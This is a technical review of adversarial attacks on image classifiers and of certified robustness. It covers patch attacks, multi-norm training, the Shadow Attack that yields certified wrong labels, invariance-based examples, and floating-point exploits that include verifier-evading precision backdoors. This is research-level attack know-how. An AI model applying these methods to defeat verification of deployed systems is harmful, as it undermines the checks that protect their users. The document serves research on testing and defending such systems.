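A patch attack can change the pixels in a small part of an image by any amount. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels covers only 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image, but the change can have an L_infinity norm of 1 and an L_2 norm of 8.7.

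In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues designed patches that work on any picture. They searched for the pattern that best made a classifier output a chosen label, on average across many images and many positions and transformations of the patch. An attacker can therefore print the patch and place it in a scene without knowing exactly what the camera will see. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reproduces their best-known example, in which a patch makes a classifier label a banana as a toaster.

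In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier gave the label they had chosen in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle.

That classifier only had to name a sign. A detector, which also has to find objects in a scene, can behave differently, and a response published the same year was titled *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). The stop-sign figures are therefore evidence about road-sign classifiers of that time, not about driverless cars. Later work also explored attacks that leave the object itself unchanged. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), for instance, uses a dotted sticker on the camera.

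Patches and stickers are easy to see, but Borji argues that this matters little when no person checks the input. An automated system that processes millions of images has to withstand visible changes too.

### Attacks that use diffusion models

Newer attacks use diffusion models, which generate realistic images. Many of these attacks change the compressed code from which the model produces an image, so a small change to the code can alter textures or background objects throughout the image.

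In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested three of these attacks and three colour attacks on a ResNet-50 trained against L_infinity perturbations of 4/255. They started from 2,966 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. They then asked 346 people to rate real and altered images from −2 (definitely modified) to 2 (definitely real).

| Attack | Type | Images that fooled the network | Rating of altered images | Rating of real images |
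|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv (hue and saturation) | colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

Natural Color Fool, which recolours parts of a scene separately, reduced the L_infinity-trained network's accuracy on these photographs from 100% to 7.8%. But people found its images the easiest to spot, and AdvPP, the attack that was hardest to spot, rarely fooled the network.

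Earlier work had described such attacks as imperceptible. Fazlija and colleagues would have accepted that description if the two average ratings had differed by no more than 0.2, but the smallest gap was 1.1. The raters judged only whether an image looked modified. An image can look edited and still clearly show a lizard, so these ratings don't show whether the altered images kept their labels. The labels are most in doubt for ACA, which often produced new pictures only vaguely like the originals.

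Fazlija and colleagues also compared the human ratings with 15 automated measures of how much an image differs from its original. Even the best measures rarely had a rank correlation with the ratings above 0.3. This is a reason for caution about replacing L_p norms with a computed perceptual distance, an approach that Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues developed in 2021.

The study is weaker evidence about current models, because the ResNet-50 dates from 2020. Fazlija and colleagues also gave the same rating task to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024. It recognised about 90% of the colour-altered images as modified, but only 61% of ACA's images and 29% of AdvPP's. These figures measure how well GPT-4o detects tampering, not whether it would mislabel the images.

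### One norm does not cover another

Certified robustness in one L_p norm need not carry over even to another L_p norm. Croce and Hein (2020) tested this on German traffic signs in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*. The table uses an L_infinity radius of 4/255 and an L_1 radius of 3. All its figures except clean accuracy come from the first 1,000 test images.

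| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified, L_infinity | Accuracy under L_1 attack | Certified, L_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.2% | 1.6% | 39.5% | 0% |
| Certified, L_infinity | 84.4% | 63.4% | 12.2% | 0% |
| Certified, L_infinity and L_1 | 84.0% | 53.0% | 50.3% | 48.5% |

The network in the second row used Wong and Kolter's certified training. Its L_infinity certificates are valid, but it did far worse under the L_1 attack than an ordinary network. An L_1 budget of 3 is enough to change three of the input's numbers by 1 each, and each of those changes is 64 times the L_infinity limit. When an L_1 attack was run on the ordinary network, none of the adversarial examples it found lay inside the L_infinity ball, and none from the L_infinity attack lay inside the L_1 ball.

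On CIFAR-10, the same kind of training helped slightly. Under L_1 attacks of radius 2, the L_infinity-certified network kept 48.1% accuracy, compared with 39.0% for the ordinary network. On MNIST, an L_infinity-certified network made errors on only 2.8% of images under L_2 attacks of size 0.3, but the verifier could certify none of the images in that norm.

The last row of the table shows Croce and Hein's own method, which trains for L_1 and L_infinity together and uses geometry to cover the norms in between. A ReLU network is linear within certain regions. If one such region contains both balls and the network's answer is constant on both, it is also constant on every straight line between them. These lines fill the convex hull of the two balls, which is larger than their union. For CIFAR-10, with an L_1 radius of 2 and an L_infinity radius of 2/255, the hull contains an L_2 ball of radius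 0.125, while the union contains one of only 0.037.

With this method, 35.4% of CIFAR-10 images were both correctly classified and certified for L_1, L_2 and L_infinity at once. None of the other methods compared certified more than 2%. Clean accuracy was 53.0%, against 61.1% for the network trained only for L_infinity, so covering several norms lowered it by another eight points.

### Training against several kinds of change

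In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh proved that robustness to one type of perturbation can conflict with robustness to another. They used an artificial problem from Tsipras and colleagues in which the label is +1 or −1, one strong feature usually equals the label, and many weak features are slightly correlated with it.

An L_infinity attack of size 2η makes the weak features look like those of the other class but can't flip the strong one. An L_1 attack of size 2 can flip the strong feature without changing the weak ones. An input from class +1 after the L_infinity attack therefore has the same distribution as an input from class −1 after the L_1 attack. In both, the strong feature is usually +1 and the weak features lean towards −1. Any label that a classifier gives such an input is wrong for one of the two classes, so the classifier's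 error rates against the two attacks average at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar, slightly weaker result for L_infinity noise and rotations. A rotation hides the strong feature by moving it among the weak ones. A classifier can resist rotations by ignoring every position where the strong feature might be, but then it must rely on the weak features, which the noise can override.

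These distributions are artificial, so the conflict may be milder in photographs. In Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 experiments, a network trained against L_infinity attacks of 4/255 kept 71.0% accuracy under them. Its accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could also choose an L_1 change of up to 7.84, and to 8.7% when the other option was rotations and shifts. A network trained only on rotations and shifts had 0% accuracy under L_infinity attacks.

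Training on the more damaging of two attacks for each image worked much better. Accuracy rose to 61.1% when the attacker could choose between L_infinity and L_1, and to 65.7% for L_infinity or rotation. Specialised networks reached 66.2% against L_1 and 71.0% against L_infinity, so training for both attacks lowered accuracy by about five points for each pair of attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) cautions that the accuracies might drop if the attacks restarted from several random points. However, Tramèr and Boneh say they used 20 restarts for their main gradient attacks on CIFAR-10.

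An attacker can also split the budget, for example by using half the rotation and half the noise. This reduced accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing L_1 and L_infinity changes reduced it less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. For a linear classifier, a mixture of two L_p attacks is never stronger than the better of the two, because its effect on the score is a weighted average of their effects.

On MNIST, training against L_1, L_2 and L_infinity attacks together largely failed. The network learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which blocks small L_infinity changes to black pixels. An L_1 or L_2 attack can push a few pixels over the threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so gradient-based attacks don't find these changes. The network looked robust during training, but attacks that don't use gradients cut its accuracy to about 50%.

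### Attacks that training did not anticipate

A defender may not know what kind of change an attacker will use. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on six attacks that L_infinity and L_2 training had not included. Four were new: artificial fog, artificial snow, a striped noise pattern, and changes to the frequencies that JPEG compression stores. The other two were warping and L_1 noise.

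A network's score for each attack is the sum of its accuracies at six attack strengths, as a percentage of the same sum for networks trained against that attack. A score of 100 means that the network does as well as those networks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against L_infinity | Average score on the six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L_infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
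| L_infinity, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L_infinity, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L_2, 2.4 | 84.7% | 61.9 | 40.0 |
| L_2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

L_p training at 4/255, the customary ImageNet radius, tripled the average score and lowered clean accuracy by less than three points. Raising the radius to 16/255 improved robustness against L_infinity attacks but reduced it against the other six attacks. A model can therefore become more robust inside the L_infinity ball and less robust outside it. L_2 training at a large radius did best on the six attacks, but its average was about half that of the specialists, and it lowered clean accuracy by ten points.

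How robust a network appears also depends on the strength of the test. Kang and colleagues found that an L_2-trained network seemed to resist small warps, but its accuracy collapsed under larger ones. In a related paper, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), they argued that robustness to any single, easily defined type of perturbation is probably not enough.

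## Can an input with a certificate still be misclassified?

An input with a certificate can still be misclassified, even without an attacker, because the certificate only proves that the network gives the same label to every input in a ball around it. That label may be wrong for the whole ball, or the ball may contain images that people would label differently. The proof may also fail in practice, because it assumes exact arithmetic and computers round their numbers.

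### Certificates for the wrong class

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) counted certificates over whole test sets. On CIFAR-10 at an L_2 radius of 0.141, a Lipschitz certifier certified 46.1% of the images, but only 36.0% were both certified and correctly classified. So about one image in ten was certified but misclassified. On HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset with two classes, the proportion was one input in five.

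On ordinary images, a certificate is still some evidence that the label is right. Murray's figures imply that the CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 78% of the certified images and 40% of the rest. But an attacker can make a certificate unreliable as evidence of a correct label.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, designed an attack that produces a wrong label and a certificate together. An ordinary attack often moves an image only just across the decision boundary, where the certified radius is small. Their Shadow Attack moves it much further and tries to keep the change hard to notice. It puts no limit on the L_p size of the perturbation δ. Instead it searches for the δ that minimises

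L(x + δ, wrong label) + λ_c·C(δ) + λ_tv·TV(δ) + λ_s·D(δ).

The loss L is low when the network assigns the wrong label with high confidence. C measures the average change in each colour channel, TV measures the differences between neighbouring pixels of δ, and D measures the differences between the colour channels of δ. The weights λ set the strength of each penalty. Together, the penalties favour faint, smooth changes in brightness. The attack tries many wrong labels and keeps the best result.

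The loss must also match the certifier. For randomised smoothing, Ghiasi and colleagues averaged it over 400 noisy copies of the image, so that the classifier would assign most copies to the wrong class. For networks trained with CROWN-IBP, they used the worst-case loss from training, which is low when the bounds certify the wrong label. The table gives the average certified L_2 radii for smoothed classifiers.

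| Dataset | σ | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had larger certified radii on average than the clean ones, so a system could not filter them out by requiring a larger radius. On ImageNet, the attacked images did not have larger average radii at the two higher noise levels, although the paper's text describes their radii as larger throughout. To save computing time, the ImageNet attack tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes, so a fuller search might find larger radii.

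The attack also worked on CROWN-IBP. On the smaller CIFAR-10 networks at an L_infinity radius of 8/255, it produced a certified wrong label for 33% of images on average. The same networks correctly classified and certified only 28% of clean images. At 2/255 the figures were 46% and 42%. (The paper's text gives about 15% for the attack at 2/255, which does not match its own table.)

This is consistent with the theorems behind the certificates. The network gives the same wrong label to every image in the certified ball around the attacked copy. It labels the original correctly, so the original must lie outside that ball. If the original also has a certificate, the two balls can't overlap, because an image in the overlap would have two labels. With radii of 0.47 and 0.65, for example, the original and the copy must be at least 1.12 apart. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, that distance is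 a change of about 5/255 to each colour value of each pixel, so a faint change can move an image well outside its certified ball.

Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that a certificate is not a good indicator that a label is correct. To rule out the Shadow Attack, the perturbation set would have to include smooth changes in brightness. Enlarging the L_p ball until it contains them is risky, because a large enough ball also contains images of other things.

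### Balls that contain other classes

At an L_infinity radius of 0.5, a classifier can't be both robust and useful. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so every value is within 0.5 of mid-grey, and an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey square. The classifier must therefore give every image certified at this radius the same label as the grey square. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so certified accuracy can't exceed 10%.

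Smaller balls can cause the same problem. At a radius of 0.4, an attacker can dim a white stroke in an MNIST digit from 1 to 0.6 and draw a new stroke at 0.4 on the black background. Changes of this kind can alter the true label without altering the network's answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call the resulting images invariance-based adversarial examples.

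The researchers started from 100 MNIST test digits. For each one, an algorithm slightly rotated and shifted images of other digits, picked the closest match, and used it to alter the original within the permitted radius. One researcher also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled altered and unaltered digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit agreed on a new label.

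| L_infinity radius | Altered by | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | algorithm | 21% |
| 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | algorithm | 37% |
| 0.4 | hand | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues tested these digits on a network with a proven accuracy of at least 87% on MNIST at radius 0.4. On the 100 digits altered by the algorithm at that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time. People had relabelled 37 of these digits, so a network that never changed its answer would have matched them about as often. On the hand-edited digits, the network's label matched people's 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it uses a definition of accuracy in which the original label is right throughout the ball. Mangal and colleagues' theorem about accuracy under attack rules this case out by assuming that the true label is constant there.

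On MNIST at radius 0.3, a standard benchmark, the best networks have a certified accuracy of about 94%. If about 21% of the balls contain a digit that people would relabel, then at least 15% of test digits have a certificate that covers a misclassified image. This estimate is rough because it is based on 100 digits. Yang and colleagues measured the distances between classes, but those distances did not reveal the problem because the altered digits are not in the dataset.

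Training for robustness made this kind of error more common. Among the digits with new labels at radius 0.3, an undefended network gave the same label as people for 33%, and a network adversarially trained at that radius did so for none. These percentages come from few images, but Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at a range of radii and found that agreement with people fell as the radius grew. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had already reported that networks trained for L_p robustness were more vulnerable to such attacks than undefended ones.

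Ordinary networks have this weakness too. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found that they could change the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing the network's hidden activations. They attribute this partly to the cross-entropy loss, which trains a network to use enough evidence to pick the right label but does little to make it use more.

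Training at a large radius can lead a network to use features that people would not. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels, which helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and remains useful when every pixel changes by 0.4. A network can rely on this number and still do well on the test set, because MNIST's centred and cleaned digits include few cases where it is misleading.

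### Why no single radius fits

Each image has a smallest change that would alter its true label. If the radius of an L_p ball exceeds the size of that change, the ball contains images that the network should label differently. A smaller ball may leave out harmless changes. This threshold varies greatly between images. In a colour photograph with channel values from 0 to 1, replacing an object that covers n pixels changes the image by at most √(3n) in the L_2 norm, which is 17 for an object of 10 by 10 pixels and 346 for one of 200 by 200.

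Even for one photograph, there may be no suitable radius. In an ImageNet example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changed the image by 19 in L_2 norm, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A certificate with a radius large enough to cover the noise also covers the pineapple image, so the network must classify the pineapple as a goldfinch.

A perfect measure of distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as classification itself. Under such a measure, every image would be closer to all images with its own label than to any image with another label. One labelled example per class would then be enough to classify every image correctly, by choosing the class of the nearest example.

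The simplest remedy is to keep the radius small enough that people's labels rarely change. Researchers certify L_2 radii of around 1 on ImageNet, far below the 19 in the goldfinch example. At larger radii, training on varied data helps somewhat. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the training digits and also added L_infinity noise, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended network. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that no method known at the time improved robustness to invariance attacks while preserving robustness to ordinary adversarial examples.

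Another option is to change the definition of robustness. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) distinguishes robustness that is "constant in the ball" from robustness that is "exact in the ball", which requires the classifier to match the true label at every point in the ball. An exact-in-the-ball certificate would rule out invariance attacks, but a verifier could prove this kind of robustness only with a mathematical description of the true labels, and nobody has one for photographs.

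### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers usually store its values in 32 bits, or about seven significant digits. Szász and colleagues illustrate the difference with a short sum. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, both orders give 1. A network layer adds up hundreds or thousands of products, in an order that depends on the hardware and software.

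Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such errors to refute the results of MIPVerify, a complete verifier. Their attack has three steps:

1. Darken a natural image until the verifier only just certifies it.
2. Use the verifier to find the point in the ball where the margin is closest to zero.
3. Make random changes of about 0.0000002 to the pixels near that point until rounding flips the network's answer.

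They tried this on 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images, running each network with five standard implementations of its convolutions. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 combinations of image and implementation. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 25 of 32 images with a fast method called Winograd convolution, but on only 6 with another method on the same graphics processor.

A looser verifier leaves a larger margin for error. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, so this attack could not refute it. Jia and Rinard did refute CROWN on a network whose weights they designed for that purpose.

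Using a formally verified certifier that computes in exact arithmetic, Murray tested whether the slack in Lipschitz certificates is also large enough to cover rounding errors. On ordinarily trained networks, he found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard radii, between 0.141 and 0.3, he attacked every certified test image and found no false certificates.

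This changed when Murray tampered with the weights of an MNIST network, adding one million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer and adjusting the next layer to cancel the addition. In exact arithmetic, this hardly changes the network. But 32-bit numbers near one million are stored in steps of 1/16, so rounding errors remain after the cancellation. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. Murray's attack refuted 24 of those certificates. On a CIFAR-10 network with similar tampering, it refuted 370, or 7.9%.

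Szász and colleagues hid backdoors that are triggered by how the computer does arithmetic rather than by the image. They added neurons that compute sums like the one above and change the network's answers when the result indicates a certain precision or order of addition. One such network had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another had 0.11% accuracy when a graphics processor handled one image at a time and 98.11% when it handled ten. All the verifiers they tested missed the precision backdoor and the hardest of three order backdoors, although this order backdoor did not activate in any of the eight environments they tried.

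Floating-point rounding can also invalidate certificates from randomised smoothing. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a base classifier that takes a single number x and checks whether (x − a) + a equals x after rounding, with a = 210/255. The check almost always succeeds when x is a noisy copy of a, but only 46% of the time when x is a noisy copy of 0. Standard smoothing therefore certified a radius of 1.26 around a, even though the smoothed classifier's prediction is different at 0, only 0.82 away. The usual proof assumes that noisy copies of nearby inputs overlap, but rounding leaves traces that show which input a copy came from.

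### What sound arithmetic costs

For smoothing, the repair adds very little computation. Voráček and Hein round each noisy image to a fixed grid and draw the rounded values directly, using random integers. When they reused the same noise for every image, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds, compared with 9.82 for the standard method, and certified accuracy was nearly the same. With this repair, their example gets a correct radius of 0.6.

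Jia and Rinard warn that, for other methods, certifying a slightly larger radius than the one reported guarantees nothing, because the numerical error depends on the network and an attacker may be able to enlarge it. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, likewise found that attacks could still succeed after they subtracted 0.1 from a computed radius. They recommend rounded interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

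Murray's repair adds a term for rounding to the Lipschitz check. The certifier approves an image only if

margin > L·epsilon + E,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin in exact arithmetic and E bounds the rounding error at the image and everywhere else in the ball. A larger L alone would not be enough, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Running the network in 64 bits as well measures part of the actual error and makes E smaller. The table shows certified accuracy for 32-bit networks.

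| Dataset | L_2 radius | Rounding ignored | Rounding bounded | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

The penalty is small except on CIFAR-10, where the images have many large values and the radius is small, so E is large compared with L·epsilon. Each check takes a few milliseconds on a laptop. The new certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and it certified no inputs at the standard radii on the networks with tampered weights.

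ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding, lost much more. Its certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network fell from 41.3% to 3.0% in 32-bit arithmetic, even though Murray undercounted its rounding errors. Neither tool lost any certificates in 64-bit arithmetic, and neither could certify any image in 16-bit arithmetic. The 16-bit result is a serious limit because specialised AI chips often use formats of 16 bits or fewer.

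Murray's guarantee also assumes that the hardware applies standard rounding after every operation, which some hardware does not do. Szász and colleagues suggest that interval bounds can be sound if the verifier uses exactly the same precision and order of operations as the deployed network. This requires the deployed network to always add numbers in the same order, and many do not. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to a coarse grid, so that rounding the result removes the error completely. However, researchers know less about how to train such networks robustly.

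Verifying the program code itself would cover these details but is not yet practical. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) ran eight software verifiers on 912 small tasks, from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the tasks and an incorrect one on 3%.

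## Can guarantees cover rotations, colour shifts, patches and text?

Researchers can certify classifiers against many changes that an L_p ball leaves out, but only if they describe those changes exactly. They usually describe a change by a few parameters, such as an angle or a hue shift, and prove that the classifier's answer stays the same for every value in a range. The copies of a photograph rotated by up to 30 degrees form a curve through the space of images, a far smaller set than any L_p ball that contains them.

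Some image changes have so few versions that a program can try them all. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues did this for whole-pixel shifts and for squares that hide part of the image in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (2019). Trying them all took less than 1.5 seconds on average on small networks. A program can't try every rotation, because there are infinitely many angles.

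### Writing the change as extra layers

Semantify-NN, the method of Mohapatra and colleagues, puts the transformation in front of the network as extra layers, so the combined network takes the transformation's parameters as input instead of the pixels. For example, a change of contrast c and brightness b turns a pixel value x into v = (1 + c)x + b, which is then clipped to between 0 and 1. Two ReLUs compute the clipped value exactly, as relu(v) − relu(v − 1).

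Hue works in a similar way. If h is the position on the colour wheel, on a scale from 0 to 6, the red part of a pure colour is

1 − relu(h − 1) + relu(h − 2) + relu(h − 4) − relu(h − 5).

At full saturation and brightness, the red channel is 1 near red, falls to 0 at green, stays at 0 until blue, and then rises again. A verifier built for L_p balls can bound the network that combines the hue shift with the classifier, using a range of hue shifts in place of the ball.

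The table shows the average change the method certified for a small convolutional CIFAR-10 network. The "pixel ball" column shows what the same verifier certified after converting the change into an L_infinity ball. The last column gives the smallest change a grid search found that fooled the network.

| Change | Pixel ball | Extra layers | Extra layers and splitting | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
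| Hue | 0.4° | 24° | 108° | 118° |
| Saturation, from 0 to 1 | 0.003 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Lightness, from 0 to 1 | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Rotation | not reported | 0.008° | 10.7° | 30.8° |

For colour changes, the certified ranges are close to the best possible. However, each test considered only one randomly chosen wrong label per image, so the range in which the model cannot predict any wrong label may be smaller.

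A verifier that uses one set of linear bounds for a whole range of transformations must also certify every blend of the images in that range. A blend of many rotated copies can look like something else, so no verifier of this kind could certify a wide range of angles in one pass. The range therefore has to be split, as in branch and bound. Rotation would have needed about 40,000 parts, but Mohapatra and colleagues reduced the work by letting groups of 100 parts share one set of bounds.

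### Bounding each pixel as the angle varies

DeepG, which Mislav Balunović and colleagues introduced in 2019, treats the whole rotation as one function instead of bounding each operation in it. For every pixel, it finds one straight line below the pixel's value and one above it, as functions of the angle. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe how it finds the lower line:

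1. Rotate the image by a sample of angles, and fit the line that lies as close as possible below the sampled values.
2. Bound how fast the gap between the pixel's value and the line can change with the angle.
3. Divide the range into short pieces and compute the gap at the middle of each.
4. Lower the line far enough to make it a valid bound between these points too.

Suppose the gap changes by at most 0.3 per degree and each piece is 0.1 degrees long. Every angle is within 0.05 degrees of the midpoint of its piece, so the gap there is at most 0.015 smaller than at the midpoint. If the smallest gap at any midpoint is 0.002, lowering the line by 0.013 ensures that the gap is never negative. A linear verifier then propagates the two lines through the network.

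The original program, DeepG, took 2,390 seconds per CIFAR-10 image to certify rotations of up to 10 degrees either way. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues replaced its repeated searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. Their version, Super-DeepG, took 7.6 seconds, though part of the gain comes from the hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. Both certified 65 of 100 test images, and the network classified 74 of the 100 correctly without rotation.

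On MNIST, Super-DeepG certified 98% of images for rotations of up to 30 degrees when the rotation range was split into 1-degree parts, which equals the network's clean accuracy. With 6-degree parts, it certified 86%. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) describes a related method that bounds each pixel's value with several connected line segments. That method certified 91% with 6-degree parts but took 28 seconds per image, compared with about one second for Super-DeepG.

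Plain intervals are faster still, but they work well only on networks trained for them. FGV, an interval-based tool, certified 63% of images for 10-degree rotations on a CIFAR-10 network trained for it. On the network from the DeepG comparison, it certified at most 23%, even when the rotations were split into parts of 0.000002 degrees. Larger images remain difficult for every method of this kind. On Tiny ImageNet, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees.

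### Why rotation is harder than brightness

Randomised smoothing can handle larger networks. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, add noise to the transformation's parameters instead of the pixels, so the classifier takes a vote over randomly transformed copies of the image. The smoothing theorem carries over to any transformation whose parameters add when it is applied twice in a row.

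Raising an image's brightness by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as raising it by 0.3, so an attacker who changes the brightness only moves the centre of the noise that smoothing adds to it. If that noise has σ = 0.2 and 99% of the votes go to one class, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change for any brightness shift below 0.2 × 2.33, or about 0.47. On an ImageNet photograph, a brightness shift of 0.4 has an L_2 norm of 155, whereas smoothing over pixels usually certifies L_2 radii of 1 or 2.

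Rotated pixels land between the points of the grid, so the program has to interpolate, and the parameters of successive transformations can then no longer be added together. Two rotations by 15 degrees give a different picture from one rotation by 30 degrees. The same happens when a row of pixels moves sideways. Shifting the row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 right by half a pixel, averaging neighbours, gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0. A second half-pixel shift gives 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, but a single shift by one pixel gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. The two results are 0.61 apart in L_2.

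Fischer and colleagues deal with this by bounding the interpolation error. If its L_2 norm is at most E, a classifier that is robust within radius E gives the same answer with or without the error. They obtain such a classifier by ordinary smoothing, which takes a vote over copies of the image with noise added to the pixels, and then take a second vote over its answers on randomly rotated copies. Their ImageNet tests used 50 rotations with 2,500 noisy copies of each, or 125,000 runs of the network per image.

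*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) avoids the nested votes. It rotates the image by many closely spaced angles and uses pixel smoothing to certify an L_2 ball around each copy. Let R be the smallest of these radii, and let M be the largest distance from any rotated copy in the range to the nearest sampled one. If M is below R, the balls cover every rotated copy in the range, so every angle is safe. To bound M, the program samples more angles in between and bounds how fast the image can change as it rotates. This takes no extra runs of the network, because it only compares images.

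The table gives certified accuracies for TSS on 500 test images per dataset. The blur figures are squared radii of the blurring filter.

| Change | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | 87.0% | 70.0% |
| Brightness and contrast ±40% | 82.4% | 61.4% |
| Blur up to 16 (CIFAR-10) or 36 (ImageNet) | 63.6% | 51.6% |
| Rotation ±10° | 70.6% | not reported |
| Rotation ±30° | 63.6% | 30.4% |
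| Scaling ±30% | 58.8% | 26.4% |

Li and colleagues list DeepG at 62.5% for 10-degree rotations on CIFAR-10 and 10.6% for 30-degree rotations, so TSS is clearly ahead on the wider range. However, the TSS guarantee is probabilistic, and TSS blacks out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture so that rotation doesn't move content in or out of view.

A certified classifier does not always resist attacks better than an ordinary one. Under the strongest scaling attacks that Li and colleagues tried on ImageNet, the smoothed classifier kept 36.4% accuracy, while an ordinary network kept 49.8%. The two were almost equal under rotation. On CIFAR-10, however, smoothing raised accuracy under 30-degree rotation attacks from 21.4% to 69.4%.

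The guarantees also depend on the formula used for each transformation. TSS treats successive brightness shifts as adding up, and does not cut brightness off at black and white as image files do. If values are cut off at 1, a pixel at 0.9 that goes up by 0.4 and then down by 0.4 ends at 0.6 instead of returning to 0.9. For translation, TSS fills the empty edge with a mirror image and again treats shifts as adding up. That is exact only if pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the other. Checking every whole-pixel shift avoids the problem, and VeriVis, which takes this approach, certified 65.0% of CIFAR-10 images for shifts of up to 20 pixels.

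*GSmooth* (2022) raises a broader objection, that these smoothing methods suit only transformations simple enough to analyse mathematically.

### Images that an attacker has already rotated

With an L_p ball, a system can certify the image it receives, because the ball around that image contains the original. This does not work for rotation, because turning the received image back by the same angle gives a blurred version of the original. The original is therefore not among the rotated copies of the received image. For this reason, certificates from DeepG or TSS start from unaltered test images. They support a claim about average accuracy under attack but can't show that a particular rotated image kept its label.

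Fischer and colleagues offer two ways to certify received images. One estimates an error bound E that holds for nearly all images of a given kind. With this bound, they certified that 91 of 100 adversarially rotated MNIST digits have the same, correct label as the originals. The guarantee fails for the few images whose error exceeds E.

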